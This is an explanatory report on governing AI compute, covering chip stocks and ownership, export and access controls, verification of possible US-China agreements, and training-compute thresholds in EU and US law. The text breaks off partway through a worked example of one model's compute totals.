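# Governing AI compute when many states and firms hold frontier-scale hardware

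## AI chips, who holds them, and what controls on them can do

Compute governance means steering the development and use of artificial intelligence by limiting who can get the hardware it runs on, keeping count of that hardware, or checking what its owners do with it. "Compute" means both processing power and the machines that supply it. This approach is easiest when a few countries and companies supply and hold nearly all of those machines, since they can then set terms for everybody else. It gets harder once rival states, big cloud companies and government-backed computing sites each hold enough to build the most advanced, or "frontier", models on their own. How close the world is to this situation depends a good deal on what one counts.

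### Chips, operations and a common unit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

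AI chips are used for training and inference. Training repeatedly runs data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Most AI chips can do both, so an owner can often switch a site from serving customers to training a new model without new hardware.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each one a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in training, about 40% of its peak rate on 16-bit numbers, a cluster of 100,000 performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It would finish a run of Grok 4's size in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or 145 days. A cluster of 700,000 would take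 about three weeks.

To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. This method compares chips on paper and ignores memory, networking and software, which also affect how much work a cluster does.

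Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, because installation takes time. The 100,000 H100s in the example above are only 0.5% of the 20 million, but running them for five months is enough for a training run as large as any publicly known one.

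### Why govern the hardware

The case for governing AI through chips starts with the fact that they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to copy. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists five properties that make compute useful for governance: it is necessary, detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it), quantifiable and concentrated.

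The compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates. It also finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cost about $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data center that large is hard to hide. Counting chips is also feasible because they are discrete objects with published specifications.

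Manufacturing is the most concentrated part of the AI chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

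*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues from these properties that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips, and can confirm that those chips are doing something harmless, few are left for a secret project. How complete the accounts must be depends on the size of the forbidden project relative to the world's stock. If the project needs 100,000 H100e and the world holds 20 million, the accounts have to be more than 99.5% complete to rule it out by counting alone. If the stock triples, as it did in 2025, and the project's needs stay the same, the accounts can miss only about 0.17% of the stock. The accounts can be much less complete if a rule covers only the very largest runs.

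There are good objections to hardware controls. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed performance level falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A control on hardware therefore delays each capability for those it keeps out, and the delay is longest at the frontier. *Mechanisms to Verify* also acknowledges that the types of compute AI needs could change. Another objection is that anyone who wants to account for nearly all chips will spend much of the effort on machines that nobody is worried about. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as ranking advertisements, smaller models and image generation.

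Controls on AI chips also face a political objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a warning by the researchers Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and that central control of compute could entrench whoever already has power. According to the paper, these tensions are structural, and better engineering alone will not remove them.

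### Where the chips stand

"Dispersal" can refer to where chips stand, who owns them, or who can make them. The three have moved in different directions.

The newest figures on where AI compute is located come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026 entry) puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%. China's share of chips by number is about 18%, higher than its share of compute because its chips are weaker on average.

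Older counts of large computing clusters gave similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US at about 75% of total performance and China at 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, advised treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Europe has roughly 5%. Its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). No construction had begun on the European Union's planned "gigafactories", large computing sites with public support, more than a year after the EU announced them.

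Sovereign clusters, meaning large AI sites that a state owns, funds or controls for national purposes, so far have more announced capacity than running hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the share held by governments and universities was shrinking as companies built faster. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe and AI, lists announced capacity of 5 GW for the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW for Saudi Arabia, 5 GW for India, 4 GW for South Korea, 3.6 GW for Canada and 2.5 GW for Brazil. Some of it may never be built. The Emirates are the most likely to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips there, compared with 24 in the US, before any delay from the war in Iran.

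This would change countries' shares of world compute less than one might think. Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 the US will still have a bit under 70% of world capacity, China about 15%, Europe slightly above 5% and everyone else around 11%. (These shares are measured in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips do less work per watt.) Absolute amounts would change much more. The same forecast has world capacity growing from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW. Eleven percent of that is 41 GW, more than the entire world had at the start of 2026. A single 1 GW site, at New Carlisle's efficiency, would hold some 640,000 H100e and could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over three weeks on the assumptions used earlier. A country with a negligible share of the world's compute could therefore have a cluster that is frontier-scale by today's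 standard, though it might not be by the standard of 2031.

### Who owns them

Ownership has become more concentrated. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, around 5 million H100e, mostly in its own TPUs (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

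That is about half of China's 10% share on the customs-based measure. The methods and periods differ, and Epoch's ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total compute. Even the lower figure is about a million H100e, ten times the cluster in the worked example, though Chinese firms spread that compute across many sites and uses.

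One company may own chips that another company uses and a foreign country hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and American hyperscalers commonly build data centers in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the US, describes how the host government, the government where the operator has its headquarters and the users' government may all assert authority over the same data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the host can tax the operator, inspect the site and impose rules on where data stays. But the host does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there, and it still depends on foreign suppliers for the next generation of chips. A data center on national soil is therefore weak evidence that the country could run a frontier project against the operator's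 wishes.

### Who can make them

Chip manufacturing has dispersed the least. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

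Much of that 4% depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch attributes about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips to foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and another 80,000 to newly smuggled HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's expected domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028 would raise that share only to about 11%. Huawei is also limited by its processors. Without the most advanced lithography machines, its manufacturing partner SMIC cannot pack transistors more densely than a "5-nanometer" process allows until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC already makes much denser chips.

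Even 4% is a lot compared with the size of a training run, though. 880,000 H100e in a year is more than New Carlisle holds. Half of those chips are a model with slower memory that Huawei designed for one stage of inference, and Huawei's software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's does, so the total doesn't amount to a ready-made training cluster. Still, a state that is far behind in total compute can have enough for one large training run.

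Chip design, unlike fabrication, is spreading, mostly among American firms. Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing power in use in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. That is more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year.

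Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

Compute has spread partly across countries and only slightly across manufacturers, while its ownership has become more concentrated. Much of the question of how to govern dispersed compute is therefore about what would still work if the Gulf's plans, Europe's plans and China's chip industry succeeded. But part of it applies now, because several holders outside any single government's control already have, or could soon have, enough compute for a training run that counts as large today.

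### The levers and what they depend on

Governments have six main ways to act on compute. They differ in whose action they need.

| Lever | What it does | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Withholds the machines and parts for making advanced chips | The states whose firms supply them |
| Chip sales | Withholds finished chips, or attaches conditions to them | The states with authority over designers and manufacturers |
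| Remote access | Refuses or limits the rental of chips at a distance | Cloud companies and the governments over them |
| Reporting | Puts large stocks of chips or large training runs on record | The owner or cloud company, under a law or treaty |
| Inspection | Lets outsiders check a site | The owner and the host state |
| Limits in hardware | Makes a chip report on its use or restrict it | The designer, and in practice the holder too |

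Controls on chipmaking tools don't require the target's cooperation, but they do require the suppliers' governments to act together, since the lithography machines are Dutch and most of the memory is Korean. They work regardless of how many countries host chips or how many companies own them. A second complete supply chain would make them ineffective, though the Huawei figures suggest that this is some years off. Their weakness is that they affect only future production, not existing chips.

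Controls on chip sales also work without the buyer's consent, but only until delivery. After that, the seller's leverage is mostly the ability to refuse future orders. Epoch's overview of AI chips found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A state that has stocked up on new chips could therefore ignore a cutoff for perhaps three or four years before its hardware fell out of frontier use. Every chip sold into a sovereign cluster puts some compute beyond the reach of sales controls. A rival manufacturer weakens the controls further, though not yet by much, because its output is only 4% of Nvidia's.

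Current ownership of AI chips favors controls on remote access. Four of the five hyperscalers rent out chips and all five are subject to American law, so the US government could use them to control access to hardware in many countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can avoid such controls by renting chips in another jurisdiction. Each large cloud company or state-backed site outside American control gives them another place to rent.

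Reporting depends more on cooperation than on supply. In one scheme the Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company confirms the notice before it grants access to the chips. Its strength is that two parties with separate interests vouch for the same run. This independent confirmation is missing when one organization both owns the chips and trains the model, as Google and Meta do and a government with its own cluster would. Reports from five companies could cover 71% of the world's compute today. Covering the rest would require reports from many more organizations, and the state-owned part would also need a second source of evidence.

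Inspection is the control that depends least on who made the chips, since an inspector can count Huawei's processors as well as Nvidia's. But it requires permission, and more governments have to give it when chips are spread across more countries. Governments with few chips may see little reason to agree, since they have little say in the result. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites work on a "Compute South", countries whose hardware suits running models better than training them, and a "Compute Desert", countries with hardly any hardware. It reports that countries in the Compute Desert have few prospects of using compute to influence AI.

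Limits built into hardware fall in between. A dominant designer could put them in every chip it sells, leaving buyers no choice. Growth would also help. If the world's stock keeps tripling each year, the chips that exist on the starting date will make up a third of all compute after one year and a ninth after two. Those chips would still be usable, however, and 20 million H100e without limits is enough for 200 clusters of 100,000. Once rivals make their own chips, each maker has to adopt the mechanism, and each holder has to believe that it contains no backdoor for the other side. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to share the authority, under which certain training runs would need approval from all, or a majority, of a set group of governments. Nobody has implemented a detailed design. The Advisory Board found that expert estimates of what hardware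 checks between states would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Controls that need no consent are at their strongest now, while TSMC, ASML and the hyperscalers dominate. Those that would still work after chips spread more widely need agreements that states have not made. On-chip checks, which are in this second group, must also be developed and installed, which the Board expects to take a few years. A government that starts work on these longer-lasting controls only after chips have finished spreading will have lost much of what it could have offered or withheld to get them accepted.

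## Deciding what states promise and who must take part

Reporting, inspection and hardware limits are all ways of checking a promise, so anyone designing an agreement on AI compute has to decide first what states will promise. Proposals range from handing over a list of chips to stopping AI development altogether. They differ in how much the party or body checking compliance (the verifier) has to see of the machines and work of the party that must show compliance (the prover).

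### Six promises and what each requires

The least demanding promise is for each state to declare its AI chips and where they are. To check the declaration, a verifier needs a way to count the chips at each site and some assurance that they stay there. It also needs production and sales records, because counting chips at declared sites can't reveal those the state left out. Locating compute is the first of three policy goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could instead report their own location, which would spare the owner those visits. But this needs better protection against tampering, since anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its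 location.

A state might also promise to give notice before any large training run. The verifier would need something to compare the notice with, such as a cloud company's record of who has booked which chips. The fullest notice would include the data, algorithm, settings and starting weights, which together are enough to reproduce the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this a training plan. Few developers would want to show one to a rival state, so a partial plan might be easier to agree on. The weak point is that a run might go unannounced. To catch such a run, the verifier needs some record of activity from every cluster large enough to host it.

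Under an inference-only promise, a state says that particular clusters will run finished models and train nothing large. The verifier then needs continuing evidence of what those clusters do. Scher and Thiergart find one fairly simple method promising, which is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out. A slow connection can carry the text a model produces but not the gradients, or corrections to the model's weights, that chips exchange during training, so the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would never see the owner's code. The method provides no evidence about clusters that aren't set up this way. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that a verifier could be highly confident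 only if it monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

A promise not to train any model above a certain size covers all of a state's chips. Checking such a promise is MIRI's second goal. The state logs what its chips do, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trust. The state then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. An equal limit puts a heavier burden of proof on a state with more chips, because it must account for a larger share of its chip-hours. Grok 4's training run took about 350 million H100-hours on the assumptions used earlier. If that were the limit, the US, with 72% of 20 million H100e, would have to account for more than 99.7% of its roughly 126 billion H100-hours a year. China, with 10%, would have to account for about 98%.

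That calculation assumes that unexplained hours at many sites could add up to one training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with only about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small sites.

Other agreements would let states train what they like but deploy only models that have passed agreed tests. The verifier must know that the model in use is the one that passed, and that the tests measure what matters. Authentic evaluation is MIRI's third goal. One tool for it is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Current versions may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. The tests are also immature. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, finds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators'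 ability to test them. Harack and colleagues add that rules on deployment are generally harder to verify than rules on development. A small amount of use may do serious harm, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on hardware outside the agreement.

A halt is politically the hardest promise for states to make, but on declared chips it is one of the easier ones to check, because an inspector who finds a cluster switched off doesn't need to know what it might have computed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat complete shutdown as the last resort for any site where monitoring leaves doubt. The difficulty is undeclared chips, since a secret project gains most when everybody else has stopped. The agreement must also define what stops, because if only training stops, researchers can keep looking for algorithms that let the next run need less compute.

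### What existing equipment can support

In a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, Harack and colleagues asked which agreements states could verify immediately and which would take five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover.

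States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project and, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse, agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks. They could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, such as a limit on training or a promise to run only inference, but Harack and colleagues expect that they could after a few years of intense work. They rate agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies as "maybe" verifiable even after five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons remain hard to verify throughout that period, because the devices move around and no military wants a rival to examine them.

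The Oxford report describes two routes for data centers. One uses "confidential computing" features, already present in some leading chips, that let a chip prove what code it ran without revealing the data. The other adds network devices outside the AI chips to record a cryptographic commitment for all traffic. A commitment is a short digital fingerprint that binds the party being checked to its data without revealing the data. Both routes also need a neutral data center, which the two sides build and guard together, so that software there can compare the fingerprints with the real data.

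The estimated timelines differ a lot. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy off-chip devices in as little as several months, though they leave open how expensive and difficult this would be at scale. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute, and might need help from both Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither side could be sure what else the other's mechanism does. The neutral data center has security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

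Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that verification is probably feasible but that most of the methods need years of research first. Both reports also assume that governments want an agreement enough to pay for it. Koopmanschap and Barten, who set politics aside in their analysis, warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. An inventory with inspections is the only one of the six promises that states could begin to verify properly with today's tools, and only if they let inspectors in.

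### A request from inside the AI companies

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers worry that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. According to experts whose views she described, no company can credibly slow down alone without risking its position to less cautious rivals.

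A copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, recorded that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, and that xAI was conspicuously missing. He also quoted Andrew Trask's rough count that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. By August 4 there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to *STATEMENT*, a message of support from US congressman Gottheimer (2026).

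Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the statement's wording as too soft about the danger, while Mowshowitz defended the ambiguity as necessary to get so many signatures. The statement doesn't choose among the six promises, but it does bear on the choice. AI agents that do research use inference, so an inference-only promise would let them keep designing better algorithms. It would only stop their owner from using the results in a large training run on the clusters the promise covers. Anyone who shares the signers' concern would want to combine an inference-only promise with other rules.

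### Three governments, one data center

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in the United Arab Emirates and rents it to a French AI developer. The three governments have authority over different things. The Emirates control the site, so they can refuse entry to inspectors, cut off the power or even seize the building. Harack and colleagues say every verification scheme must allow for the possibility of seizure. The US has authority over the cloud company and can order it to report its chips or drop a customer. France has authority over the developer, which knows what it is training.

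| Promise | Emirates (host) | United States (owner) | France (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Admits inspectors | Orders the company to declare its chips | No role |
| Notice of large runs | No role | Orders the company to confirm the notice | Orders the developer to give notice |
| Inference only, or a training limit | Allows monitoring equipment | Orders the company to keep logs | Orders the developer to explain its jobs |
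| Evaluated models only | Allows checks on the site | Orders the company to refuse other models | Orders the developer to submit its model |
| Halt | Can cut the power | Orders the company to switch off | Orders the developer to stop |

If only the US and China have signed an agreement, the US can have the site's chips declared but can't promise a Chinese inspector entry to the building. It also can't rely on French law to make the developer submit its model, although the cloud company could require this in the rental contract. A declaration and a notice could therefore work without the other two governments, but an inspected training limit needs at least the Emirates' consent. The agreement should also name the government responsible for each part of the job, or all three may leave the site off their lists on the grounds that another government is responsible for it.

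### What a US-China agreement would cover

An agreement covering all chips in the US and China would reach 82% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's customs-based figures. At that share, 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents delivered by the end of 2025 would fall outside the agreement, enough for 36 clusters of 100,000. Each cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months.

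An agreement could count compute by owner instead of by location, which would bring in the data center in the Emirates. The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies just over 5%, about 76% together. The share for all American and Chinese companies must be higher, because that figure omits smaller American owners such as xAI. An agreement could also cover chips that meet either the location test or the ownership test. If American companies owned half of the compute outside the United States and China, coverage would rise to 91%, leaving out 1.8 million H100e.

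Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. An honest Chinese inventory would have to list those chips and might expose how they got past American controls, so China would have good reason to leave them out unless the agreement included some kind of amnesty.

The combined US and Chinese share of world compute capacity might not change much by 2031. On the national shares that Europe 2031 assumes, the two countries would have about 84% of capacity, measured in gigawatts. But the remaining 16% would be about 59 GW, roughly twice the whole world's capacity at the start of 2026.

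### Two parties or many

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", argued in comments that Mowshowitz collected that an agreement would need only the US and China to begin with. Other countries that the two could influence might then join. A two-party negotiation is simpler, and Harack and colleagues think a permanent international institution is most valuable when three or more states have to cooperate.

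The main argument for a wide treaty is that a company facing a training limit can rent chips in a country that hasn't joined, and 3.6 million H100e is plenty of capacity for that. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be controlled, wherever it is. Who must join then depends on what states promise. A treaty needs few members if only an enormous cluster could break its limit, but it needs more as better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous.

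Starting with two parties makes most sense for inventories and notices, because each side learns something about its main rival even if nobody else joins. It makes much less sense for a halt, which would give every outsider with a large cluster a chance to catch up. The two parties could extend their agreement by selling chips only to buyers who accept the same declarations. This could work for now, because most countries depend on American chip designs. But it would also impose duties on countries that had no say in writing them, and some might look for other suppliers.

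### What the cloud companies can report

Hyperscalers already have much of the information that an inventory or a notice requires. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish between checking where an exported chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. They look for methods that the US export agency, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place within about a year. A cloud company should know where its own chips are and who pays for them, but it may know much less about what a customer computes.

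A compute provider's reports are most useful when another company trains the model. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, so a second company could confirm the developer's notice for most of their large runs.

Dozens of smaller AI cloud companies operate alongside the five hyperscalers. Projects that Nvidia labels "sovereign AI" made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of them. A duty on companies could therefore apply to many of these national projects, if the governments behind them agree to impose it.

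China would still have little reason to trust a report that Amazon files with the US government, and the US would have little reason to trust one that a Chinese cloud company files with China's. Harack and colleagues call this arrangement indirect verification, because the verifier relies on a national regulator for its information. States being checked tend to like it because it protects their secrets, though verifiers tend to prefer direct access. One compromise is peer review. In the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, member states send experts to assess how well other members apply the rules. For AI compute, companies could file routine reports with their national regulators, while foreign experts examined those regulators and visited a sample of the sites.

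## Agreeing on a unit of compute and a threshold

Two governments that agree to exchange chip inventories or limit training have to use the same unit. They can measure the operations used to train a model, the performance of a single chip, the size of a stock of chips, or the electricity a site can draw. These measures don't convert exactly into one another, so the choice of unit affects who the agreement covers.

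### Four ways to measure compute

Total training FLOP counts the operations used to train a model. The total is the same whether the developer used one cluster or ten, so it suits rules that require notice of large training runs or limit training. However, an inspector visiting a data center can count the chips but can't directly observe how many operations went into a particular model.

American export controls rate individual chips by total processing performance (TPP):

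TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is twice its MacTOPS multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and the formula doubles it because each step is two operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. The controls of October 2023 set the main threshold at 4,800. TPP is useful for deciding which chips an agreement should treat as AI chips, but it doesn't measure how many chips a buyer has, and a buyer with enough chips just under the threshold can still build a large cluster.

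H100-equivalents (H100e) measure a stock, so they are the natural unit for an inventory. But they leave out memory and the connections between chips, so Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 that also covers these. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two states that counted only H100e would have missed much of that growth. A safer inventory would list the number of chips of each type, from which either side could calculate any index it wanted.

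A site's power capacity, in megawatts, can be estimated from outside. At New Carlisle's efficiency, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 64,000 H100e, or one per 1.6 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a limit in megawatts permits more computing each time the owner replaces the hardware. It also allows a state with inefficient chips less computing than a rival with more efficient ones. Power capacity is therefore better used to decide which sites to examine than to limit how much computing they may do.

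### Converting FLOP into days

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple formula for the size of a training run:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak rate, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission uses 989 trillion operations a second as the H100's peak. At 40% utilization, each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s then reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

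| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 700,000 (New Carlisle) | 10 hours | 4 days |

With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 23 days at 50% utilization, 29 days at 40% and 39 days at 30%. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak rate, which could cut the 29 days to about 15. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests using the peak rate for the smallest number format as a cautious baseline, although this may overstate the total compute.

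A second method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Two of these operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameters. Total training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. The chip-based and model-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based method for regulation because developers guard their model designs and data more closely than their chip-hours.

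The conversion matters for the timing of notices. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A cluster the size of New Carlisle could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four days, so a developer that waited until the model crossed the threshold might give notice after the run was over. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the run starts that a model will cross the threshold.

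### The thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The draft guidelines had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

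American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both use it, and both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally planned to identify large developers by whether they had spent $100 million on compute (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

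The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would put 10²⁶ into federal law. It defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which also sets it at 10²⁶.

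| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What counts toward it | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Training, fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Commission can add or exempt models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Compute that directly updates the weights | Model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Published July 2025; not binding |
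| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original run and later fine-tuning | Revenue, for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Revenue, for the heaviest duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Cumulative training compute | Further conditions in the decree | In force since January 2026 |
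| US FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes | Revenue and AI spending | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times the 10²⁶ threshold and 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### One model, several totals

Agreeing on 10²⁶ settles little until the parties also agree on what to add up. Take an invented model whose developer spent:

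- 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, the main run that gives a model its general abilities
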